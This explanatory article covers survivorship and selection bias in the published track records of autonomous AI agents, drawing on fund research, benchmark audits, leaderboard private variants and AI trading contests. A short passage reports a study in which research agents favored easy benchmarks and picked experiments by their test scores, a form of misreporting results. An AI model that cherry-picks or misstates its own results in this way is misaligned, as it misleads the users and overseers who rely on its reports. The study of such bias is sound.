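# Survivorship and selection bias in reported track records of autonomous AI agents

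## Track records of AI agents and how selection distorts them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, acting with little or no human direction. Agents trade shares, repair software and run scientific experiments, and the people who build, sell or use them publish results to show how well they work. A track record is the past results offered as evidence of an agent's performance. It misleads when results are included because they were good. This problem is much older than AI. Investors know it from fund companies that quietly close their losing funds, and many of the tools for dealing with it come from finance.

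Here, a run is one complete execution of an agent, on one task or over one trading period. A configuration is a fixed choice of model, prompt, tools and settings. A trial is any alternative that someone evaluated and could have reported. Ten runs of one configuration count as one trial if the developer committed in advance to publishing their average, but as ten trials if the developer was free to publish the best one.

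| | Trading | Coding | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Reads prices and news, buys and sells shares | Takes a bug report, edits the code | Proposes a hypothesis, tests it, writes a paper |
| Run | One simulated year of trading | One attempt at one bug | One project, from idea to finished paper |
| Configuration | A model with a set prompt and a cap on each holding | The same model with a test runner and a 30-minute limit | A model with a literature search tool and a fixed computing budget |
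| Trial | Each strategy the agent backtests before settling on one | Each setup the developer scores before publishing a figure | Each experiment that could have gone into the paper |
| Track record | Two years of monthly returns | "62 of 100 tasks solved" | A list of accepted papers |

A backtest is a simulation of how a trading strategy would have done on past data. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give the example of a simple rule to own a share whenever its average price over the last m days is higher than its average over the last n days, where m is less than n. Suppose an agent sets m at 10 and n at 50 and backtests the rule on prices from 2021 to 2025. The simulated portfolio earns 9% a year on average, the risk-free rate is 3%, and the yearly return above that rate has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. The Sharpe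 ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that excess return, so here it is 6 divided by 12, or 0.5.

Nothing is wrong with that number so far. But the agent could just as easily have tried 9 and 45, or 12 and 60, and kept the pair that performed best. That pair's Sharpe ratio would then be in-sample, because it comes from the data the agent used to choose the pair. An out-of-sample figure comes from data that wasn't used to build or choose the strategy.

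### Four routes into the record

Selection bias is the error that arises when a result's chance of being recorded depends on the result itself. Survivorship bias is the form of selection bias in which the record omits runs, agents, funds or companies that failed or closed. Selection can distort a track record in four ways, which are worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies.

Leaving out failed runs can inflate an agent's reported success rate even when no data is fabricated. Suppose a coding agent attempts 100 tasks, solves 40, fails 40 and hits its time limit on the other 20. If the developer treats the timeouts as technical faults and excludes them, the published success rate is 40 out of 80, or 50%, instead of 40%.

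The owner of a trading agent with three years of history can make its record look better by starting the chart at the beginning of a good stretch. The choice of benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, can distort the records of coding and research agents in the same way, and sometimes the agent itself makes that choice. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) gave 20 purpose-built benchmarks to The AI Scientist v2, an open-source system that takes a project from hypothesis to finished paper, and told it to pick four. When the prompt listed the best known score on each benchmark, 47% of the picks came from the easiest of five difficulty tiers, compared with 18% when it didn't. Agent Laboratory, the other system they tested, did not favor easy benchmarks. About four times in five, it picked the first four on the list.

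Developers also report only their best configuration, and research agents can do the same with their own experiments. Luo and colleagues tested how two such systems choose which experiment to include in a paper. They took five candidate experiments from a project, ranked the same way on training, validation and test data, and then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results now had the worst test result. This change should not have affected the choice, since test data should be used only for one final check. Both systems systematically favored the candidates with strong test scores, even when the other evidence was weak, so the test score in the resulting paper is no longer out of sample.

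Finally, selection can happen at publication. If forty teams each test one agent once, and only the three with striking results publish, readers of those three papers get a false picture even though no team hid any of its own trials.

The routes also combine. A developer who runs eight configurations in each of four quarters has 32 results to choose from, though the finished chart shows only one. A critic who picks the most embarrassing of those 32 results introduces an equally large error against the agent.

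### How good the best of N looks

Suppose N agents have no skill, their scores differ only by luck, one agent's luck has nothing to do with another's, and the scores follow a normal distribution. Measure a score x in standard deviations from the average. The chance that one agent scores below x is Φ(x), the cumulative normal distribution, and the chance that all N do is Φ(x) multiplied by itself N times. The average score of the best agent follows from that:

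$$e_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, N \, \varphi(x) \, \Phi(x)^{N-1} \, dx$$

where φ is the bell curve itself. The integral has no simple general solution, but a computer evaluates it in an instant. Gwern, in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, tabulates 1.54 for N = 10, 2.07 for N = 32 and 2.51 for N = 100. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, arrives at the same place from the average gap between the best and the worst of N, which is exactly twice as large. For N = 1,000 a short formula from Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, gives 3.24.

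A single unskilled agent has about a 7% chance of scoring more than 1.5 standard deviations above average. Among ten such agents, the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

Multiplying these numbers by the standard deviation and adding the average gives actual scores. A coding agent with an even chance of passing each of 100 tasks has an average score of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, so the best of ten runs averages about 58. For trading, Bailey and colleagues use the fact that when a strategy's true Sharpe ratio is zero, its annual Sharpe ratio measured over y years varies around zero with a standard deviation of roughly 1/√y, or 0.45 over five years.

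| Independent trials | Best, in standard deviations above average | Best score on 100 tasks (true average 50) | Best five-year Sharpe ratio (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 58 | 0.69 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 60 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 63 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 66 | 1.45 |

Going from one trial to ten raises the expected best result by 1.5 standard deviations, while going from 100 to 1,000 raises it by only 0.7, so even a modest search can produce an impressive record. Bailey and colleagues conclude that with five years of data a researcher should try no more than 45 independent configurations, and that beyond this a worthless strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 is "almost guaranteed" to turn up. This slightly overstates the risk, because at 45 trials the best worthless strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 1 on average, and the chance that at least one reaches 1 is about 44%. Still, a result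 that luck alone produces nearly half the time is not a sound basis for investing. Bailey and López de Prado (2014) used the same reasoning to develop a correction in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*.

The assumption that no agent has any skill matters. When agents differ greatly in ability and luck plays a small part, the top scorer usually is the best agent, and its score needs little correction. Pav (2026), in *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, found this in simulations with one good strategy among 100, once the gap between good and bad was wide. In the less clear-cut conditions that traders more often face, the winning score is a poor guide. Pav also simulated 60,000 searches, each of which kept the strategy with the highest backtested Sharpe ratio, and compared that figure with the strategy's true Sharpe ratio. The rank correlation was 0.21, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering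 and 0 none, so comparing two developers' best backtests provides about as weak a guide to which strategy is better.

### What agents change

Selection distorts human analysts' track records too, but agents can try many more strategies. A person who tests strategies by hand spends hours on each and remembers roughly how many came before. *What survives honest evaluation* (Gencay, 2026) points out that an agent that proposes, backtests and revises strategies in a loop can get through dozens before a person looks at any result. Even an honest operator who sees only the final output cannot report how many strategies the agent tried.

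Gencay built a system that logs every trial and had an agent running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, compose 100 strategies for large US stocks using data from 2017 to 2021. Including a few reference strategies, the log contained 102 trials. The best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, compared with 1.15 for buying and holding the stocks. Over the next four years, whose data the agent had not seen, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 0.18, compared with 0.60 for buying and holding, and its total return was 4.7%, compared with 40.8%. Selection may not explain the whole drop, since buying and holding also did much worse in the later period. Four years is also a short test, and the 95% confidence interval for the later Sharpe ratio runs from −0.80 to 1.14, though even the upper end is well below 1.69. A stronger model might find better strategies, but it would also make it easy to run ten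 thousand trials, which would increase the selection bias.

Researchers who do count their trials report large numbers. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), a study of trading models, had logged 545 trials when it evaluated its pre-specified strategies, and 1,620 after some further exploration. With 139 days of test data, the best of 545 unskilled strategies would average a daily Sharpe ratio of about 0.26, or above 4 annualized. All of the study's portfolios fell well below that level.

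Treating all 545 trials as independent probably sets that bar too high. Trials that share most of their ingredients tend to get lucky or unlucky together, so the best one beats the average by less. If every pair of trials has the same correlation ρ, the best of N is √(1 − ρ) times e_N above average. A correlation of 0.75 halves the effect, so the best of 100 is 1.25 standard deviations above average instead of 2.5. Pav notes that as ρ approaches 1, the errors become perfectly correlated, so the highest score belongs to the truly best strategy and picking it adds no bias.

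Agents seem to repeat themselves. The 99 valid strategies in Gencay's search used only 22 distinct combinations of market signals, and in all five repetitions of a smaller search, the agent settled on the same basic idea. A correction based on the raw number of trials can therefore be too large. But if the test period happened to suit the one idea behind all the variants, they will all look good, and counting the trials won't reveal that shared luck.

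Gencay argues that results are inflated in the same way when coding agents are scored on tasks they have practiced on and when research agents report their best hypothesis. That seems mathematically right, but the experiments cover only trading.

### Done once, or done reliably

Selection affects existence claims very differently from rate claims, so how much it matters depends on the claim. An existence claim is that something happened at least once, such as an agent proving a particular theorem or fixing a particular bug. A rate claim is about how often an agent succeeds, how reliably, or at what cost.

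Suppose an agent attempts 400 open problems and solves 12, with proofs that a proof-checking program accepts. Those proofs are valid however many other attempts failed, because the program checks each proof on its own. But if the developer publishes only the 12 solutions and 8 attempts that came close, and advertises a 60% success rate, it overstates the true rate of 3%. Leaving out the failures also understates the cost. If each attempt costs $200, a solved problem costs about $6,700 once the failures are counted, rather than $200.

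Other existence claims are true but not very useful. An agent may well have returned 60% last year, but an investor wants to know whether it tends to make money, which is a rate claim. Accepted papers fall somewhere in between. Luo and colleagues note that papers from AI systems, written with varying amounts of human help, passed peer review at workshops of ICLR 2025 and at the main ACL 2025 conference, both well-known AI venues. But reviewers are less consistent than proof checkers, and someone who submits enough mediocre papers will eventually get one in, so what an acceptance implies about quality depends on how many other papers were submitted.

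Claims about rates therefore need a denominator, the total number of attempts that produced the reported successes. Bailey and colleagues observed in 2014 that financial analysts rarely give one for their backtests. Readers can't easily work it out from the finished product. When Luo and colleagues had a language model check AI-written papers for flaws such as selective reporting, it was right 51% of the time, about chance, when given only the paper, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code.

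## Find the runs and agents missing from the record

Since at least the early 1990s, economists who study investment funds have been identifying funds missing from the record and measuring how much they matter. Agent records can have all the same gaps as fund databases, which can omit funds that closed, accept flattering histories from funds that join late, and include privately tested funds only after someone has chosen to release them.

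### What fund databases leave out

Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002), in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, assembled the returns of all known US diversified stock funds from 1962 to 1995. Of the 2,071 funds, 725 had disappeared by the end, and these had trailed the survivors by about 4 percentage points a year. Because only 3.6% of funds disappeared in an average year, leaving them out raised the average annual return by only 0.07 points in one-year samples and about 1 point in samples longer than 15 years.

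The bias grows with the length of the sample because funds tend to close after several bad years rather than one. A return from the final year is included only if the fund survived one review, while a return from ten years earlier is included only if the fund survived several. Carhart and colleagues prove that if a single bad year were enough to close a fund, the bias would be the same in samples of any length.

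Elton, Gruber and Blake (1995), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, followed every fund that existed at the end of 1976 and used merger terms to work out what investors in merged funds received. Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems*, cite their estimate of survivorship bias as 0.9% a year. They add that most trading agents face a similar problem in their test data, because developers choose the list of stocks at the time of the test. An agent that picks from today's list can't pick a company that has since gone bankrupt.

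Hedge fund databases have another gap because funds report to them voluntarily, as Liang (2000) notes in *Hedge Funds: The Living and the Dead*. Managers can wait to see how a fund performs before applying, so funds that do badly in that time never apply, and those that do well can submit their earlier returns along with the new ones, a practice known as backfill.

Fund companies also start several funds privately and later open some of them to the public, a practice called incubation. *Mutual Fund Incubation* (Evans, 2010) found that funds in incubation beat other funds by 3.5%, adjusted for risk, and that the advantage disappeared once they opened. *Watch Out for Fairy Tale Returns*, from the Darden School of Business, describes a firm that incubated about a dozen funds and publicized one that had returned 30%. Investors put over $2 billion into that fund, but its public performance was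 mediocre.

Shirley and Stark (2016), in *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?*, found that many released funds had done badly in incubation, often in categories that attract a lot of money regardless of past returns. An outsider can't tell these funds from the ones picked for their good returns, but the remedy is the same for both. Evans found that filtering out young funds removes the bias but filtering out small funds does not.

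| Fund practice | Agent counterpart | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Listing only funds that still operate | A platform ranks only the agents that are still active | Every agent ever started, with its last recorded value |
| Backfilling earlier returns | A developer announces an agent in June with a chart that starts in January | The record from the announcement onward |
| Incubating many funds, opening a few | A developer tests 20 configurations privately and releases one | The number tested and all their scores |

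Adding the closed funds back still leaves some bias in the data. A fund that closes after a run of bad luck has no chance to recover, so its short record understates its skill. A study summarized by CFA Institute (2013) estimates this reverse survivorship bias at roughly 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points a year. Similarly, an agent that its owner shut down after one bad week may have been no worse than the agents left running.

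### How closing the losers creates winners

Suppose somebody starts 1,000 trading agents that have no skill, so each has an even chance of beating the group's median return in any quarter. About 500 will beat it in the first quarter, 250 in the first two, 125 in the first three and 62 in all four. If the owner deletes the rest, every remaining agent will have a perfect record for the year. About 31 of those 62 will fall below the original group's median in the next quarter. Even a person who starts only 16 such agents should expect one of them to finish the year with a perfect record.

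Missing funds can also distort evidence about whether good performance lasts. Risky funds tend either to fail and vanish or to do very well, so the risky funds that survive often lead two years in a row. *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues, 1992) showed with numerical examples that this effect could be strong enough to explain the evidence available at the time that past returns predicted future ones.

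Later work was less alarming. *Survivorship Bias and Attrition Effects in Measures of Performance Persistence* (Carpenter and Lynch, 1999) reports simulations in which closing funds based on a single period's performance never produced as much false persistence as recent studies had found. Carhart and colleagues found that in real data, looking only at survivors weakened the evidence of persistence. That makes sense if funds close based on several years' results, because an early loser that is still open must have recovered, which makes losers seem to bounce back. Anyone reading a list of surviving agents therefore needs to know what rule the operator used to shut down the others.

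### Account for every run

A good starting point for finding all the runs and agents behind a record is data that the developer can't easily alter later. Model providers bill for every call, exchanges keep order histories, public blockchains show each account's transactions, and deleting a numbered run leaves a gap in the sequence. Each launched run then goes into exactly one category: finished, failed, timed out, stopped by the operator, excluded as a technical fault, or still going. The category counts must add up to the number launched. The list should include private tests, as well as code changes that a developer abandoned before anyone else saw them.

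Restarts need particular care because they can hide earlier losses. Suppose an owner gives an agent $10,000, stops it after it loses $3,000, and restarts it with a new $10,000 that grows to $12,000. A chart that begins at the restart shows a 20% gain, although the two runs together lost $1,000.

Often some of the results are gone for good, but the total still limits what the success rate could have been. If a developer launched N runs and reported r of them, of which s succeeded, then

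$$\frac{s}{N} \;\le\; \text{success rate} \;\le\; \frac{s + (N - r)}{N}$$

The lower limit assumes that every unreported run failed, and the upper limit assumes that every one succeeded. If a developer launched 20 runs and reported 8, of which 6 succeeded, the reported success rate is 75%, but the true rate for all 20 runs lies between 30% (6 of 20) and 90% (18 of 20). The width of the range always equals the share of runs missing, which is 60% here.

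Partial information about the missing runs narrows the range of possible success rates. If billing records show that 5 of the 12 missing runs hit their time limit without an answer, the upper limit drops to 13 out of 20, or 65%, which rules out the advertised 75%. Without a total, the report is nearly useless. If the developer had launched 200 runs, the same 6 successes would fit any rate from 3% to 99%.

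The 75% would still be a fair estimate if something unrelated to the results, such as a power cut, had wiped out the missing runs. Timeouts are usually related to the results, because hard tasks take longer.

### Runs that the software drops

Runs can go missing without anyone deciding to hide them. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, audited 50 popular code repositories that calculate scores for agents and language models, and checked how each one handles events such as crashes, timeouts and unreadable answers. None of the 50 reported the number of failed, errored or skipped runs next to the headline score. Nine logged failures somewhere else, 31 dropped them with no visible count, and 11 had a flaw serious enough to change the number that a paper would cite. (These add up to 51 because one repository handles two sets of tests differently.)

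Mishandled crashes can raise or lower an agent's score. WebArena, a test for agents that use websites, averages only the tasks that reach the scoring step, so a task that crashes drops out of the denominator. In Verifiers, a library for training models, a crash in the scoring code gives the agent a zero even though the agent didn't cause it. Masters and colleagues chose the repositories by category rather than at random, and they recorded how the code treats failures, not how many runs it had dropped. The audit therefore shows that readers lack that count, but it doesn't show how far off the published scores are.

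For a handful of benchmarks they did measure the effect of reporting rules, by scoring the same saved outputs in different ways.

| Benchmark | Change in the rule | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | Tasks with no submission count as failures, or don't count | One agent's lead over another falls from 15.6 to 13.3 points |
| τ-bench (serving customers with software tools) | Graders check the final database, or the tool calls | Changes of up to 16.9 points; GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap places |
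| MLE-bench (machine learning competitions) | A pass means beating the median entry, or winning gold | Pass rate falls from 34.2% to 13.3% |
| HumanEval (short programming problems) | Different scoring code | 0.6 points |

Only the first row is about missing runs. Its two agents used the same model, but one submitted nothing on 50 of the 500 tasks and the other on 4, so leaving those tasks out favors the agent with more missing submissions. The other rows show that a score can change a lot even when every run is present. Neither definition of a pass on MLE-bench is wrong, but a reader who sees "34.2%" without the definition could easily mistake it for a medal rate.

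Operators continue to revise such rules. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company changed how its agent leaderboard detects failed commands, because the old method had flagged correct tests and empty searches as failures and missed some real errors. Scores from before and after the change aren't directly comparable.

Masters and colleagues propose that developers publish a "rollout card" with each score, containing the full record of the runs, the scoring rule, and a list of what the score leaves out. They acknowledge that the card wouldn't prevent selective reporting.

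### Private variants on a public leaderboard

The closest parallel to fund incubation comes from Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena. Users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. The entries were language models rather than agents, but the selection works the same way.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, sampled votes from January to March 2025 and traced anonymous entries back to their makers. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Companies could see each variant's score and didn't have to publish it.

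To find out how much luck could contribute, they entered two identical copies of one model under different labels. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It wrote that any company could test as many variants as capacity allowed, that the policy had been public since March 2024, and that the two copies' scores were within each other's margin of error. The last point is correct, but a company that can keep the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise.

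The sharper disagreement is over how much companies gain. Singh and colleagues simulated the practice, but their paper reports the result inconsistently. A summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena objected that the simulated spread between variants was arbitrary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks toward zero as new votes arrive.

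The best-of-N formula helps to reconcile these numbers. The identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points, so if those are the usual 95% intervals, each score had a standard error of about 10. The best of 27 identical copies would then score about 20 points too high, and the excess would shrink with more votes per copy. Gains of 50 or 100 points require variants that actually differ, and some of that gain is real, because the company has found a model that Arena's voters prefer. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the critics work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

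LMArena did change its rules. Under its May 2025 policy, it labeled a score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes came in, but only if more than 10 variants had been tested at once (LMArena, 2025). In September, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), a "preliminary" label replaced that threshold for any model tested anonymously before release. This deals with much of the luck in the scores, since votes cast after release are out-of-sample data.

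Singh and colleagues had asked for permanent publication of every score and a strict limit on private variants, perhaps three at a time. Arena's April 30 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still allows multiple private variants with no fixed limit, and their results go only to the company that submitted them. A later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these terms. Neither version requires anyone to publish how many variants came before the one on the leaderboard.

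The tested model can also differ from the released one. Willison (2025) quotes the operator of the Arena leaderboard as saying Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference." Companies that put a model on the leaderboard before its public release must now confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical.

### Two trading fleets, losers included

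DX Research Group, a company that builds trading agents, has published results for two whole fleets of agents instead of a few chosen accounts. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis et al., 2026) reports that the first fleet, DX Terminal Pro, ran for 21 days from February 26, 2026. Users funded 3,505 accounts with real money in the cryptocurrency ether. In each account, an agent running on the open-weight model Qwen3-235B traded 12 memecoins, tokens whose value depends mostly on their popularity.

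The median account ended with 49.2% of its starting value, and 16.2% of accounts made a profit. Those nearly 570 profitable accounts are more than enough for an advertisement to feature only winners without inventing any.

The paper's totals look much better than its median. Users deposited 4,984 ether and withdrew 4,589, or 92%. The two figures can both be right if large accounts lost a smaller share of their money than small ones, or if a lot of the money was never traded, but the paper gives no breakdown by account size. The median is the better guide to what happened to a typical user.

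High fees make it hard to judge the agents' decisions from these returns. Each trade cost 2.3%, so an account that traded its whole balance 30 times would have lost half of it even if prices never moved. Active accounts averaged about 87 blockchain actions each, though many of those may have involved only part of the balance. The organizers also removed the weakest token from time to time.

In the second fleet, DXAP, users created agents to trade perpetual futures on the Hyperliquid exchange. These contracts follow an asset's price and never expire. Between June 8 and August 15, 2026, the fleet included 500 to 599 agents, but only 91 to 117 were active at once. A ranking of active agents would have omitted roughly four out of five. The lab's own totals ranged from 336 to 599, depending on its rules for which agents to include.

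Barton and colleagues compared the fleet with ordinary Hyperliquid traders over the days before August 15.

| | DXAP agents | Retail traders |
|---|---|---|
| Completed trades that made money (4 days) | 41% of 353 | 50% of 16,009 |
| Median return per completed trade (4 days) | −0.094% | +0.002% |
| Median holding time (4 days) | 2.05 hours | 2.18 hours |
| Accounts in profit (1 week) | 15% of 117 | 53% of 4,828 |
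| Trades that bet on a rising price | about 78% | about 60% |

From June 8 to July 26, the fleet's closed trades lost $217,000 at a standard fee. They would have lost $148,000 without fees, so fees account for about a third of the loss.

Most of that money was in simulated accounts. These started with $10,000 each and traded at live prices, but their orders didn't affect those prices, they didn't pay the exchange's funding charges, and the simulation closed out overextended positions later than Hyperliquid would have. These shortcuts probably made the agents look better than they would have with real money. But people may set up an agent more recklessly when nothing is at stake, whereas the retail traders were risking their own savings.

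The retail sample has a survivorship problem too. Barton and colleagues took it from a leaderboard and kept only traders with balances between $1,000 and $100,000, so someone who had lost nearly everything would have dropped out. They describe the sample as 1,961 traders, but the weekly figure covers 4,828 accounts, and they don't explain the difference.

The periods are also very short. Trades made on the same day tend to win or lose together, and the lab estimates that intervals that ignore this are about 2.5 times too narrow. With that adjustment, the agents' 41% across 353 trades is about 1.4 standard errors below 50%, rather than more than three, and a gap that size could easily be chance. The 38-point gap in profitable accounts is too large to dismiss in the same way, but it comes from a single week, and agents that mostly bet on rising prices will do badly together whenever prices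 fall. The agents were also similar, since 86 of the 91 active on July 22 ran on the same model, qwen3.7-plus.

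## Check the period, the end date and the comparison

A record that includes every run can still mislead if its owner chose the dates, the assets or the benchmark after seeing the results. Public trading contests show how much those choices matter, because outsiders can follow every account from day to day.

### Alpha Arena's first season

The best-known of these contests is Alpha Arena, run by the AI startup Nof1. In October 2025 it gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the models all had the same instructions and received only numbers, such as prices and trading volumes, and no news. Every two or three minutes each model could open, hold or close a position, and no human intervened. The models could also use leverage to take positions larger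 than their accounts.

The contest lasted 17 days. Two sets of final results have been published. One is in Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). The other is in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, which gives balances shared by Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang.

| Model | Return (Sina) | Return from the founder's balances (ForkLog) |
|---|---|---|
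| Qwen3 Max | +22.3% | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.9% | +4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.8% | −42.0% |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% | −57.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.7% | −45.6% |
| GPT-5 | −62.7% | −58.7% |

The lists agree on the top two models but put Grok and Gemini in opposite orders, and neither outlet explains why. The figures may come from slightly different times, which would matter because the value of a leveraged account changes quickly. In an example that Nof1 published, Claude's account went from a 2.6% gain on the morning of October 19 to a 23.0% gain less than 16 hours later. By then the account was worth $12,300 and held about $91,000 of bets on rising prices, so a 1% fall in prices would have reduced its value by more than 7%. Claude finished the contest with a large loss.

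The choice of end date matters even more for DeepSeek. Ross (2025, *Zero alpha*) notes that around October 27 both DeepSeek and Qwen had more than doubled their money. DeepSeek's profit exceeded $13,000 at one point, but a week after October 27 it was $489. Anyone who ended the record at the peak could have truthfully reported that an AI agent had doubled its money in under two weeks.

While those two models were still far ahead, Ross simulated random trading on the same coins, with similar leverage and a similar number of trades. About 10% of the random traders did as well as the best model. With six independent random traders, the chance that at least one does that well is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. Six models trading the same coins aren't fully independent, which lowers the figure somewhat, but the contest provided little evidence of skill even when the two models were far ahead.

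Nof1 handled this better than many of the people who publicized the results. It announced the closing time while the contest was still running, so it couldn't wait for better results before ending it. It also warned that "early successes may be the result of luck" and that rankings had varied from run to run. During several trial runs before the launch, Nof1 revised the instructions because the models were trading too often and losing their gains to fees. Its post describes how the models behaved in those runs but doesn't give their returns.

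### Thirty-two accounts and one winner

Season 1.5 ran for two weeks, until December 3, 2025, and used tokens that track US technology stocks. Eight models each traded in four settings, with $10,000 per account. ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025) describes the settings. In New Baseline, the models had news and a memory. In Monk Mode, they were told to protect their capital. In Situational Awareness, they could see their rivals' results, and in Max Leverage, they had to use high leverage on every trade. Gemini 3 Pro led after the first day.

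Only six of the 32 accounts made a profit, and all 32 together lost about a third of their money, according to a Bloomberg report carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026). The winner was a "mystery model" that turned out to be xAI's Grok 4.20. The news site Aigazine and other outlets publicized its success with very different numbers.

| Publicized figure | Return | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
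| $11,060 | 10.6% | Average of its four accounts | Gairola (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok 4.20 Beats OpenAI, Google Models In Live Stock Trading* |
| 12.11% | 12.1% | Average of its four accounts | Aigazine |
| 34.59% | 34.6% | Situational Awareness account | Aigazine |
| $14,673 | 46.7% | Situational Awareness account | Aigazine |
| $16,171 | 61.7% | Top account | Aigazine |
| $16,968 | 69.7% | Top account | Aigazine |

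The spread comes partly from the setting and partly from the date the returns were measured, since Aigazine was still tracking the accounts after the contest closed. When the best account was up 34.59%, the other three were up 3.66%, 1.93% and 0.48%. The four accounts averaged 10.2%, or 2.0% without the best one.

Musk shared a post that called Grok the only model to make a profit. Grok was the only model to average a profit across its four accounts, but two of the six profitable accounts belonged to other models.

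The 34.59% return is weak evidence of skill. Luck alone would put the best of 32 equally skilled entries about two standard deviations above average, and this account finished roughly there if returns varied as much as in Season 1. Grok's profits in all four of its accounts are more interesting. If six profits had landed at random among the 32 accounts, the chance that some model would get four of them would have been about 1 in 300. But one model trading the same stocks over the same two weeks probably made similar bets in every setting, so the same luck may explain all four profits.

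Sina reports that Season 2 had not started by November 27, 2026, and that the plan is for a longer contest with comparisons such as buying and holding. SUI Group, which co-led a $15 million investment in Nof1 in May 2026, expects the season to feature Nof1's own models. Nof1 would then be both organizer and contestant, which would make setting the dates and the benchmark in advance especially important.

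### A different test, a different order

HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) reports on ten models that traded mainly currencies, starting in April 2026. Each had $100,000 of starting capital and the same data, tools and leverage settings. After six weeks Qwen was up 9.9% and DeepSeek was down 15.1%. (The press release names Qwen as the most profitable model but elsewhere credits Kimi with the strongest return.)

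| Model family | Alpha Arena Season 1, crypto | Alpha Arena Season 1.5, US stock tokens | HKU, mostly currencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +22.3% | −40.5% | +9.9% |
| DeepSeek | +4.9% | −40.6% | −15.1% |
| GPT | −62.7% | −10.9% | About even |

The Season 1.5 column is based on balances that Aigazine published shortly after the close. The same versions of Qwen and DeepSeek that had come first and second in Season 1 lost about 40% a few weeks later. HKU used newer versions, which could explain part of the difference in its results, but a change in the models can't explain the reversal between the two Alpha Arena seasons. The assets, the instructions and the market had all changed between those seasons.

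HKU Business School calls its six-week period a snapshot and warns against treating it as a measure of long-term ability. Jiang, Li and colleagues add in *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* that the evaluation is still running, so the published ranking depends on when they chose to report.

With enough trading contests between AI models, anyone can find a winner to advertise. ThinkAdvisor cites a count by the blog Flat Circle, which followed 11 of these contests. Every contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. Jim Moran, who writes the blog, thinks the contests understate what agents could do, because the models lack the private research and efficient trade execution that a large hedge fund would give them.

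### Six months or twenty years

Backtests can cover far longer periods than live contests, but many published tests of trading agents are short. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier agents, including FinMem, tested on five stocks over six months, and TradingAgents, tested on three stocks over three months. Researchers also tend to pick famous companies such as Tesla and Amazon, which had already done extremely well. A live contest can use popular stocks without this selection bias because nobody knows yet how they will do.

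Li and colleagues first reran FinMem over its original test period, October 6, 2022 to April 10, 2023, with two OpenAI models and trading commissions included.

| Stock | FinMem, published | FinMem, rerun with GPT-4o-mini | FinMem, rerun with GPT-4o | Buy and hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | +61.8% | +19.9% | +5.3% | −20.5% |
| Netflix | +36.4% | +32.5% | +16.2% | +43.1% |
| Amazon | +4.9% | +2.8% | −20.1% | −13.3% |
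| Microsoft | +23.3% | −7.1% | +12.8% | +21.2% |

In all three versions, FinMem beat holding Tesla but trailed holding Netflix. Its published gain on Microsoft was only 2 points better than doing nothing. Someone could therefore make the agent look good or bad by choosing which of these stocks to report.

The most quoted example of a reversed result also involves Microsoft. FinMem's published return of +23.26% became −22.04% in a test that ran two months longer. Nguyen and Pham attribute the change to a slightly different window and the inclusion of trading costs, but the extra two months can hardly explain it. The agent would have had to lose 37% in those months, while the stock rose about 9%. Li and colleagues took the −22.04% from a paper introducing FinCon, a newer agent from some of FinMem's developers, who used FinMem as a baseline. The two figures almost certainly come from different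 runs or setups, as well as different periods. The reversal therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the dates, though it still shows how fragile the original result was.

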